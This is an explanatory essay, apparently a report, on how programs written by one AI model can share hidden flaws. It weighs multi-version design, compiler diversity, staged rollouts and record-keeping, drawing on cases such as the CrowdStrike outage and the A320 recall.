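where 0.25 is the variance of the outcomes and 0.04 is the variance of each set of forecasts. The models' 0.74 to 0.82 therefore says little about shared mistakes. It is more telling that all three overestimated the chance that things would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Taking the mean of the three forecasts would leave an overestimate of 11 points.

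### Why a second model may not know better

Spiro suggests that models make similar mistakes because companies train them on much of the same internet text, adjust them with similar human feedback and build them on similar architectures. The study could not separate these causes.

Recent theory helps show why the data matter. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines when several predictors trained on one dataset can avoid all failing on the same case. Suppose several banks use such predictors to approve loans, and one applicant in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group that always repays. A dataset of 1,000 past loans has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If the group is missing, all the predictors may reject these applicants, however often the banks repeat the training, because the data contain no evidence that the group repays.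 The banks would need about 4,600 loans to bring the chance of such a gap below 1%.

Other mistakes come from chance in training, and repeating the training on the same data can help a lot with these. Cohen and colleagues consider learners whose predictions depend little on the particular training sample. They prove that if a single run is accurate enough on a given case, the chance that every run fails on that case usually falls exponentially with the number of runs.

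An earlier result shows that, in an idealized setting, two predictors trained on separate halves of the data can fail together less often than a single predictor trained on all of it fails, even though each of the two is less accurate.

The theory covers yes-or-no predictions, not programs, and the wholesaler can't split a commercial model's training data. But the distinction is still useful. If a model handles leap days correctly in most samples, another sample from it may fix a mistake. If public code usually gets something wrong, another company's model has probably learned the same mistake. The wholesaler's own returns policy may not be in any model's training data, so every model has to get it from the prompt.

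It is also unclear how far the results for multiple-choice questions apply to code. A program can go wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice question has wrong answers, so two faulty programs have more ways to differ. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) analyzes 86,726 AI-written programs that would not compile or that crashed, and reports that the types of error varied strongly among seven models and four programming languages. This variation is mildly encouraging for mixing models, but testing would catch most of these errors anyway. The comparisons of failure vectors are a better guide to latent defects, and they show a clear but limited benefit from mixing models.

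### Several ordinary versions or one good one

The money for a second and third version could go into improving the first instead. The software engineer Les Hatton argued in 1997 that several versions are the better choice. As *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) summarizes his argument, three programs of ordinary quality that vote should be more reliable than one program made with the best methods, even though the three programs' failures overlap. Hatton also expected the advantage of voting to grow as the required reliability rose.

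This depends on an assumption that Littlewood and colleagues tested with data from two experiments. In the results of Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, they imitated a better development process by removing the worst programs one at a time:

| Worst programs removed | Failures per million inputs, one program | Failures per million inputs, vote among three | Improvement from voting |
|---|---|---|---|
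| None | about 700 | 37 | 19-fold |
| 4 | 191 | 26 | 7-fold |
| 9 | 70 | 1.5 | 47-fold |
| 15 | 17 | 0.2 | 92-fold |

The improvement shrinks at first and then grows, which on the whole supports Hatton. But the last row, with 12 programs left, is weak evidence because the published average implies only about four joint failures in a million inputs.

NASA's experiment with 20 navigation programs gave the opposite result. Voting helped least when the programs were most reliable. Researchers tested the programs under six conditions, with different numbers of failed sensors. In the easiest condition, a single program failed on 38 inputs in a million, and voting only halved that rate. In a much harder one, a single program failed on about 6,400 inputs in a million, and voting cut the rate by a factor of 64.

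Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was meant to answer this question. The NASA data are especially hard to use here because only the conditions changed, not the programs. Still, the two results are reason enough not to assume that the advantage will grow.

AI models make it cheap to produce an extra version, which favors Hatton's argument, but they make it just as cheap to try several models and keep the best. On the 224 programming problems that Nogueira and colleagues used, GPT-OSS alone was right 98% of the time, and no mixture of models beat it. The best mixture of two, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS, was right 97% of the time after voting. In the interceptor experiment, the accepted Codex programs never failed, so voting could not have improved on them.

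A large gain from voting may therefore only mean that some voters were weak. The wholesaler should first find the best single generator for its own kind of work, then consider what a second one would add. Even the best generator may not be enough on its own, because its remaining mistakes could be in all 100 programs.

### The layer at which versions differ

Separate versions have worked very well for compilers, which translate source code into a form that a computer can run. Over almost three years, one research group generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers, and compared how the compiled programs behaved. The group reported about 300 bugs but never saw two independent compilers produce the same wrong result.

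The group thinks this is because most of these bugs were deep in the optimizer, the part of a compiler that rewrites a program to make it faster. Each compiler's optimizer represents programs in its own way, so its developers face problems that the definition of C doesn't cover. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, more of the work was close to the specification, which everyone shared. However, comparing compilers can't reveal a mistake that they all make, and the group left out some obscure parts of C, where shared mistakes seem more likely.

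Experiments with programs that shut down nuclear reactors also suggest that the shared mistakes that survive testing tend to come from the specification. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes an experiment in which 12 of 104 known faults came from the specification. Acceptance testing removed most of the programmers' own mistakes but few of those from the specification, which accounted for 10 of the 18 faults left.

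In another experiment, experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote one program each, and every fault came from a gap or ambiguity in the requirements. Even so, five of the seven faults were in only one program, because the teams had filled the gaps differently. In a later rerun, comparing the programs with one another revealed 31 of 33 faults. The wholesaler could use a second model this way before deployment. If one model counts the 30 days from the order and another from the delivery, the first disagreement shows that the prompt is unclear, and the company can discard the second version.

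The specification can also make programs fail together when their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose the company refunds any plant that arrived damaged and applies the 30-day rule to the rest. If 90% of returned plants arrived damaged, a mistake in the date calculation can affect the result only for the other 10%. Two programs with unrelated date mistakes then fail together ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent, because both can fail only on those returns. Bishop calls this error masking and suspects that it made the interceptor task something of a worst case.

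### Using one model's variants against compiler faults

Even one model can supply useful diversity if the likely flaw is in the compiler. *Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that uses GPT-4o to rewrite a function in different ways. The tool compiles and tests each variant, then uses a proof tool to check that the variant does the same thing as the original for every input. It then builds a program that runs all the versions and stops if they disagree.

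One study tested variants of 30 short functions from software such as OpenSSL and FFmpeg, with ten variants of each in C and ten in Go. Of the 600 variants, 455 passed their tests, but a proof tool could prove only 170 equivalent to the original. Some of the rest were correct code that the tool couldn't handle, but others were wrong. One passed its tests but gave a different answer from the original when its two inputs were 131,074 and 51,111,936, which few testers would think to try.

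The researchers then tried three known bugs in Clang, a widely used C compiler, that silently produced wrong answers. Each bug affected the original function but none of the variants, so the combined program stopped instead of returning a wrong number.

The proofs had already removed GPT-4o's own mistakes, so it didn't matter that one model had written every variant. But the method works only for functions that calculate a result and change nothing else, and running two versions takes about twice as long as running one. Stopping is also a poor outcome for a program that has to keep running.

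### Aircraft, spacecraft and nuclear plants

*Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, describes how Airbus combines several kinds of difference between its primary and secondary flight control computers. On the A380, the two types have different processors, and different tools generate their code from different specifications. The secondary computers do a simpler job, with less attention to passenger comfort, and the engineers expect this to make them more robust. Airbus already develops the software to the strictest aviation standard, so the second type is there to protect against faults that process misses.

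Design diversity has helped at least twice in service, both times against hardware problems. On one Airbus A320 flight, the air conditioning failed and both primary computers stopped in the heat because their batch contained a component with the wrong temperature range. On an A340, an odd fault in a single component temporarily disabled all three primary computers.

Airbus also found that having two teams work separately doesn't keep their designs different. As the number of component suppliers fell, the teams became likely to pick some of the same parts by accident, so they now agree in advance to choose different ones. A company using two AI models has the same problem if both tend to choose the same packages. It could tell the second model which packages to avoid.

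Boeing, by contrast, first tried three isolated programming teams for the 777 and then gave up the idea. On a pilots' forum, Bernd quotes Boeing's Y. C. Yeh, who explained the decision by writing that "it is most often the basic requirements which are erroneous or misinterpreted". Programmers can catch such errors by talking to the engineers, which isolation rules forbid. Garlington (1996), an engineer at Lockheed, recalled in an online discussion that the 777 used one set of source code, compiled with three compilers for three kinds of processor.

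Boeing's approach fits the evidence from compilers quite well, because it used diversity where separate versions tend to fail differently and close contact where they tend to fail alike. But it did not guarantee correct software. In 2005, US regulators issued an urgent order because software in the 777's sensor unit could use data from sensors that had already failed. The cause was probably a lapse in the requirements, which more compilers would not have corrected.

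On the Space Shuttle, four computers ran the same flight software, written by IBM. Because one programming mistake could have stopped all four, a fifth ran a simpler backup written by Rockwell. The backup never had to take over in flight. But using two different systems meant they had to be synchronized, and a failure to synchronize delayed the first launch, in April 1981, by two days. The cause was a small timing error in the primary software, which had about a 1 in 67 chance of appearing when the crew started the computers.

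Canada's CANDU reactors avoid much of this trouble by using two different computer systems, each of which can stop the reactor on its own, so no vote is needed. One drops rods into the reactor, and the other injects a liquid that absorbs neutrons.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has moved from a fairly strict demand for diversity to a more flexible one. Under its 1993 policy, applicants had to assume that a common-cause failure could disable a digital safety system, and to provide a different means of doing the job if the consequences required it. In 2023 the commissioners kept that option but also let applicants use a risk analysis to justify other measures, so that some can do without a second automatic system. The change reflects the fact that a diverse system costs money, adds complications, and sometimes removes only a small risk.

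### A compiler that hides a flaw

A second generator is most valuable when somebody may have tampered with the first. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, described the classic case in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

Thompson changed a C compiler so that whenever it compiled the login program, it added a secret password that always worked. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have seen this change, so he added a second one, which made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled its own source. He could then delete both from the source, and each new compiler would still add the password to the login program, even though neither program's source code showed any sign of it.

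David A. Wheeler developed a check for this called diverse double-compiling. Suppose someone suspects compiler A and has its source code and an unrelated compiler, T.

1. Compile A's source with T. The result is a new compiler, which should behave as A's source says.
2. Compile A's source again, this time with the new compiler.
3. Compare the result, bit by bit, with what the suspect compiler A produces from the same source.

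The compiler from the first step will differ internally from A because T translates code differently. But it should behave the same way, so the compilers in the third step should be identical. If they aren't, something other than the source has affected the result. Wheeler's demonstrations included one on GCC, a widely used compiler, with Intel's compiler as T.

T only has to lack the particular trick. It doesn't have to be better than A or free of bugs. An unrelated compiler is unlikely to contain the same trick unless the same attacker tampered with both. But unrelated compilers can still share an honest mistake, because two careful authors can make it for the same reason.

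The check doesn't apply directly to AI models. It works for compilers because a compiler's source determines exactly what the compiler should produce. Two models given the same request will write different programs, and both may be right, so the wholesaler can only compare what the programs do. Tests before deployment would probably miss a secret password that only one program accepts, since both would reject ordinary wrong passwords. If both programs ran in daily use, their responses would differ the first time somebody tried the secret password. Even that comparison could fail if the attacker had planted the flaw in public code that both models learned from.

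### Deciding for each job

The choice is easier for one job at a time than for all 100 programs together. A reasonable order is:

1. Correct the specification, since every version will follow it.
2. Find the best single generator, and estimate how often its program would still fail.
3. Decide what should happen when two versions disagree. If many answers are acceptable, as with delivery routes, comparing them is of little use.
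4. Choose the difference that suits the flaw the company fears, such as another compiler for compiler faults or another model for one model's habits.
5. Add the cost of the extra versions and the failures of whatever compares them, and see whether the remaining benefit is worth it.

The voter or comparison program in the last step needs care because it has no backup. It should be short enough for a person to read. It also needs a sensible tolerance, or it will flag a mismatch whenever two correct programs round a refund differently.

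If an employee can settle disagreements between versions, two versions may be safer than three. Suppose each version independently has a 90% chance of being faultless. The chance that at least two of three versions are faultless is 97.2%. With only two versions, the chance that at least one is faultless is 99%, and in that case any wrong answer from the other causes a disagreement. The employee examines every disagreement, so the wrong answer doesn't go unnoticed.

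Suppose the refund program, which handles 720 returns a year, gets 1% of them wrong, 0.4% because the specification is unclear and 0.6% because of programming mistakes. If a second model wrote another version, both programs would make the same programming mistake on only 0.1% of returns, though the program that compares them would add errors on another 0.05%.

| Choice | Wrong refunds a year |
|---|---|
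| One program | 7.2 |
| Two programs and an employee for disputes | 4.0 |
| One program with a corrected specification | 4.3 |
| Both improvements | 1.1 |

Clarifying one sentence achieves nearly as much as adding a second program. If a wrong refund costs $40, the second program by itself saves about $130 a year, which would barely cover its maintenance.

The frost alarms are different. Suppose there are 20 frosty nights a year, a missed frost costs $50,000, and each alarm is not working 1% of the time. With one alarm, the expected loss is $10,000 a year. Adding a second alarm from the same generator, with half of its failures from common causes, lowers this to about $5,000. If using a different generator or a mechanical thermostat for the second alarm cut that share to 5%, the expected loss would be about $600. Either alarm can ring on its own, so the system needs no voter, which could itself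 fail. But someone still has to choose the temperature at which the alarms ring. If both are set at −2°C and the seedlings die at 0°C, the company will lose the seedlings even if both alarms work.

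## Limiting the damage if a shared flaw gets through

A shared flaw can get through despite good trials, a corrected specification and a second generator. The harm then depends on how many programs it reaches at once and how quickly they can be repaired. The wholesaler can influence both before it knows what the flaw is.

### Matching exposure to repair capacity

Suppose the wholesaler can cope with 30 broken programs at a time, by repairing them or having employees do the jobs by hand. Each month, there is a 1% chance for each generator that some event triggers a flaw in all its programs. If one generator wrote all 100 programs, there is a 1% chance each month that all of them break and 70 jobs have to wait.

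If four independent generators wrote 25 programs each, one flaw breaks only 25, which the company can handle. It runs out of capacity only if at least two generators fail in the same month. The chance of that is one minus the chance that none fails and the chance that exactly one does:

1 − 0.99⁴ − 4 × 0.01 × 0.99³ ≈ 0.06%

In exchange, the chance of some outbreak rises from 1% to 3.9%. The last column assumes that half of each generator's risk comes from flaws that all the generators share:

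| Generators | Programs each | Chance of some outbreak, if independent | Chance that more than 30 break, if independent | The same, with half the risk in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 50 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 33 or 34 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 25 | 3.9% | 0.06% | 0.51% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.6% | 0.0002% | 0.50% |

By this measure, two or three generators are worse than one, because a single flaw still breaks more programs than the company can repair, and more generators could have such a flaw. Adding generators helps only when each one produces fewer programs than the company can repair. A company that caps each generator's share should therefore start from the number of failures it can handle.

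When half the risk is shared, the chance of exceeding capacity can't fall below 0.5%, no matter how many generators the company adds. The last column is probably more realistic, because models from different companies share many mistakes.

Raising the capacity can work just as well. If the wholesaler could handle 50 broken programs, two independent generators would be enough, with a 0.01% chance of exceeding that limit. Keeping the old forms and spreadsheets, and having employees use them occasionally, may cost less than adding a third and fourth generator.

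### Starting the programs in waves

The wholesaler put all 100 programs into full use in November. It could instead have started 25 a month. Suppose all 100 share a flaw whose trigger has a 1 in 60 chance of turning up on any day, and the company stops the rollout as soon as it does:

| First appearance of the trigger | Chance | Programs in use |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 40% | 25 |
| Second month | 24% | 50 |
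| Third month | 14% | 75 |
| Later | 22% | 100 |

On average, the flaw reaches about 55 programs instead of 100, but the number stays within the capacity of 30 only 40% of the time. Waiting two months after the first wave would raise that to 64%, though employees would have to keep doing the other 75 jobs for longer.

Waves also help with triggers that depend on a program's age. If the model gives every program a security certificate that expires after a year, 100 programs that started on the same day will stop on the same day. If they start in waves of 25, a month apart, the first 25 will stop a month before the next 25. But waves don't help with a flaw triggered by the leap day in 2028, because all 100 programs will have been running for more than a year by then.

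### The argument over software monoculture

Security researchers have argued for decades about how much it matters that so many computers run the same software. Geer, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, thinks the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to call this a "monoculture", in 1997. *CyberInsecurity*, by Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), is the best-known statement of the case against monoculture. At the time, Microsoft's Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating systems and similar software sold in the United States. Worms such as Slammer had spread quickly because the next computer they reached was very likely to be running the software they attacked.

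Geer and colleagues distinguish protection against random faults from protection against attacks. A spare computer protects against random faults because it is unlikely to break at the same moment as the main one, but an attack that works on every computer of that type will work on the spare too. Protecting against such an attack takes different kinds of computers, much as a farmer plants more than one crop in case of blight.

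A trade association that had criticized Microsoft during the company's antitrust case published the report. Geer lost his job at a security consultancy after it came out.

The usual reply is that uniform systems are cheaper to secure. A company with one operating system needs one set of experts and can test and install one patch. A second system adds its own flaws, and an attacker who needs only one way in can choose the weaker system.

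In 2009, Ken Birman and Fred Schneider argued that a monoculture can be a sensible choice if software automatically makes each copy slightly different. According to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), Microsoft had already announced in March 2006 that Windows Vista would scramble its code, and Geer felt "total vindication". Vista loaded parts of the system at one of 256 possible places in memory, so an attack that relied on knowing the place would usually crash the program instead of taking it over.

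Scrambling where each copy of a program sits in memory gives a company most of the savings of a single product while making one kind of attack much harder. But it helps only when the flaw's trigger depends on details that the scrambling changes. A refund program that counts 30 days from the wrong date will do so wherever it sits in memory.

Programs written by one AI model fit neither side of this debate very well. The wholesaler saves some effort by using one generator, since it has only one model's habits to learn. But its programs are not copies of one product. If 30 of them contain the same misreading in different forms, the company has the shared risk of a monoculture without its main advantage, which is that one patch can repair every copy.

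### When everyone chooses the best tool

Picking the most reliable model makes sense for one company, but the result can be bad if every company does the same. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows how this can happen even without a sudden disaster. In the paper's model, companies take turns hiring from the same applicants, and each chooses between a shared ranking algorithm and its own less accurate evaluators.

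A simplified version shows how it works. Two companies each hire one person, in random order, and only one of the applicants is outstanding. The algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time and last otherwise. Each company's own interviewers rank her first only 50% of the time and last otherwise, but the two companies' interviewers make their mistakes independently. Each company's chance of hiring her is:

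| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses interviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Company uses the algorithm | 35% | 52.5% |
| Company uses interviewers | 32.5% | 37.5% |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both companies use it, and each has a 35% chance of hiring her. Each would have had a 37.5% chance if both had kept their interviewers. When both use the algorithm and it misjudges her, neither hires her. With separate interviewers, the company that chooses second may still hire her if the first misjudges her.

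Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen under fairly general assumptions about ranking errors. The loss need not be large, and in this example it is about 7%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an upper limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

Neither result measures how bad a shared software flaw could be, because both concern hiring, where no event like a leap day triggers the same failure everywhere at once. But the same conflict between individual and collective interests exists in software. Suppose every garden wholesaler in a region uses the same excellent model to write its programs. Each has the lowest failure rate it can get, but when the programs fail together, all the wholesalers call the same few repair firms on the same morning, and nurseries can't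 buy from a competitor instead. No wholesaler can fix this by switching to a worse model on its own. But it can cap the model's share of its own programs, and it has reason to, because it bears the full loss if they fail together.

A shared flaw can also concentrate the harm on a few people. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) examines whether shared algorithms cause the same people to get bad results everywhere. If the wholesaler's programs all mishandle names with apostrophes, a customer called O'Neill might have trouble with orders, credit and refunds, even though each program is right for 99% of customers.

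### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the flaw passed every check.

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches a computer for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a mistake can crash the whole machine. The company sends out new versions of the sensor and also small data files with patterns for it to look for.

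In February 2024, a new version of the sensor added a type of pattern for attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The type's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm while the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, because the sensor then never tried to read the missing value.

| Check | Why it missed the flaw |
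|---|---|
| 12 automated test cases | All had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Stress test in March | The test pattern matched any value |
| Four patterns in real use, March and April | None used the 21st field |
| Automatic validation in July | The validator also assumed 21 values |

One of the two patterns released on 19 July was the first to use the 21st field. The sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, reached an invalid part of memory and crashed Windows. Because the sensor loads early in startup, many computers crashed again whenever they restarted, and people had to repair them by hand. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows sensors were back online.

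The four earlier patterns had run on a very large number of computers without failing, but their success gave no evidence about the 21st field. The validator was a separate program, yet it relied on the same wrong definition as the patterns it checked. An AI model that writes both a program and its tests can similarly put the same wrong assumption in both.

CrowdStrike had not been releasing these data files in stages. The file crashed a computer the next time Windows reported a relevant event, so even a brief first stage would probably have revealed the flaw. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. If it had first sent the file to one computer in 1,000 and waited two hours, about 8,500 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

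The data file that triggered the defect needed a staged release. Releasing the February sensor version in stages would not have helped, because the defect had no effect for five months. The wholesaler should likewise stage changes to shared price lists, templates and settings, even if the programs that read them have run for months.

CrowdStrike has since added the missing checks. It now sends each new pattern to a small test group first, then to increasingly larger groups. Customers also have more control over when they receive these files.

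### The Airbus A320 recall of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command while cruising at 35,000 feet. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 people had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial site that republishes US accident investigations. The autopilot stayed on, and the crew diverted to Tampa. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigators, adds that the movement lasted four to five seconds and probably happened as control switched from one flight computer to another.

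The aircraft has two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which move control surfaces on the tail and wings. *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian solar research centre SIDC, describes Airbus's investigation, in which engineers tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts. They ruled out all but one, a high-energy particle that had changed a bit in the computer's memory from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

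Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025), sent to airlines on 28 November, traced the weakness to one combination of hardware and software, the ELAC B with software version L104. Earlier versions did not have the weakness. In the worst case, the elevator could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

The exact flaw in L104 is not public. Daniels, a safety engineer, explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026) that software can protect important data by keeping three copies and restoring any copy that changes. Daniels guesses that L104 added a function without enough of this protection and without a cross-check by another computer. Airbus told the BBC that its fix refreshes the data so quickly that a corrupted value has no time to affect the controls, according to a passage in Slashdot's *Was the Airbus A320 Recall Caused By Cosmic Rays?*.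 The US investigation was still open in May 2026.

The trigger is also uncertain. Airbus (2025) blamed "intense solar radiation", but SIDC points out that no solar particle storm was under way that day, so a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is more likely. This matters for joint failure because a solar storm raises the risk for many aircraft at once, whereas cosmic rays strike them one at a time. On 11 November, a solar storm raised radiation at cruising altitude to nearly ten times its normal level, the highest in almost 20 years. Airbus had not yet identified the problem, so thousands of A320s presumably still had L104.

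Airlines responded much faster than CrowdStrike's customers could. European and US regulators ordered them to fix affected aircraft before their next flight. On 1 December, fewer than 100 of the roughly 6,000 aircraft that might have needed the fix were still waiting for it, according to Airbus (2025).

Airbus acted after one incident, and the repair was quick partly because airlines could identify the affected computers by part number. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), the European regulator's current order, lists 3945129118 for one L104 unit and 3945129117 for its safe predecessor. Such records also let airlines skip aircraft that didn't need the work. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 US aircraft, but only about 550 needed a change.

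Airlines could also go back to a trusted earlier version, L103+, with only about three hours of labour per aircraft. The wholesaler's programs may have no earlier version. In that case the fallback is the employee who used to do the job, and the company should keep the instructions and access that this person would need.

### Keeping records and searching the whole set

The wholesaler can prepare a similar response by recording a few facts when it creates each program:

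| Record for each program | Use after a failure |
|---|---|
| Model, exact version and date | Find other programs from the same generator |
| Prompt and instruction files | Find programs that followed the same mistaken sentence |
| Packages and copied code | Find programs that contain the same part |
| Inputs and dates it has passed | See whether any trial included the trigger |
| Start date and fallback | Decide which programs to stop and who takes over |

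The company should record the exact version of the model, not just its brand name, because the supplier may change the model behind that name. It should also save the prompt, since a single phrase such as "within 30 days" can be the flaw.

One failure should then prompt a check of the other programs for the same flaw. Suppose the invoice program mishandles a credit written in parentheses. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that this is an isolated mistake and a 50% chance that the generator tends to repeat it, in which case each of the other 99 programs has a 30% chance of sharing it. On average, about 15 of the others would be faulty, even though nobody has complained about them.

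The company can learn a lot by testing ten of the others. If all ten handle the credit correctly, the chance of a habit falls to

0.5 × 0.7¹⁰ / (0.5 × 0.7¹⁰ + 0.5) ≈ 2.7%

and the expected number of faulty programs among the remaining 89 is less than one. If even one of the ten fails, the slip was not a one-off, and the company should expect about 27 more. The ten should include programs with different jobs, since ten invoice programs would reveal little about the refund letters.

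A reasonable order of work is:

1. Stop the failing program and switch to its fallback.
2. Find the simplest input, date or load that reproduces the failure.
3. Use the records to list the programs most likely to share the flaw.
4. Adapt the trigger to each of them and run it, starting where a failure would cost most.
5. Search the rest, including by meaning, because a misread rule may look different in every program.

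An AI model other than the generator can do much of the search in the last step. If the first failure was serious, the company may have to stop the most dangerous programs before the search is finished, as the regulators did with the A320.

### Why regenerating a program may restore the flaw

If a faulty program is replaced with a new one from the same model, the new one may have the same flaw, because the model still has the same tendencies and the prompt may still contain the same ambiguity.

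Deng and colleagues found that when an agent rebuilt features that had once been insecure, 26% of the results were faulty. At that rate, about eight of 30 regenerated programs would still be faulty. Repeated attempts would help less than one might expect, because the flaws tended to return on the same tasks.

Replacing the program also loses the evidence from the old program's trial. The new program may handle the credit correctly but make a new mistake with delivery charges. A small correction to the existing program keeps more of that evidence, though the company should still repeat the important tests.

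If the company does regenerate, it should first add the missing rule to the prompt, and then run the input that caused the failure. That input should stay in the tests for every later program. Similarly, the European directive for the A320 requires airlines to replace L104 and forbids them to reinstall it on those aircraft.

### Faster attacks and faster repairs

Most of the triggers so far have been accidents, but an attacker can choose when to trigger a flaw and can do so in every affected program at the same time. AI tools are making such flaws quicker to find. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI has measurably changed the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Kovacs (2026), in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*, reports that the flaws AI finds are also more likely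 to let an attacker run commands on someone else's computer.

*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes an attack at the end of August 2026. The source is an investment firm's newsletter, but the figures come from the security company GreyNoise. One person used a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program through two flaws that had been public for four days. The agents went from an empty workspace to their first real victim in under four hours. In the full campaign the next morning, they broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds, and the total reached 395 in 48 countries. The agents used a cheap model that anyone can download.

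Attackers may not need the details of a flaw to find it. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose agents found a flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about", before the public patch was available. This is a particular problem for shared flaws, because repairing one program can reveal the flaw in the others. If the wholesaler sold its programs to other companies, it should search all 100 for the flaw before publishing the first repair. Keeping the code secret would be only a partial defence, since an attacker could ask the same model for similar programs and study those.

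*Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a security researcher's view that AI has so far helped people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them. That is reassuring about the average flaw, but less so about a flaw that one model has put into thousands of programs, which is a more attractive target. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, Google's security chief for products, deSouza (2026), expects AI to eventually make code harder to attack, with a dangerous period until then.

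The same tools help with repairs. An agent that can find a flaw from a rumour can also check all 100 of the wholesaler's programs for it overnight. Testing and releasing the repairs may then take longer than writing them. If the wholesaler installs a bad repair everywhere at once, it can cause a widespread outage, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did, but while it waits, the unrepaired programs stay open to attack.

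Suppose a repair has a 2% chance of breaking every program that receives it, and an attack would hit every program still without it. The table shows how many of the 100 programs the company would lose on average:

| Release of the repair | 1% chance of attack per day | 10% chance of attack per day |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 at once | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Five first, the rest a day later | 1.1 | 9.6 |
| Five first, the rest an hour later | 0.1 | 0.5 |

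A day's delay is worthwhile only if an attack is unlikely. An hour's delay is better than none whether or not an attack is likely, provided an hour is long enough to notice a bad repair. An hour would have been long enough to notice CrowdStrike's crash, but not a mistake that appears only in the month-end accounts. The company can shorten the wait by running the first five programs on saved inputs, including some from a month-end, as soon as they have the repair. It can also disconnect the other 95 from the internet in the meantime, if they can work without it for an hour.
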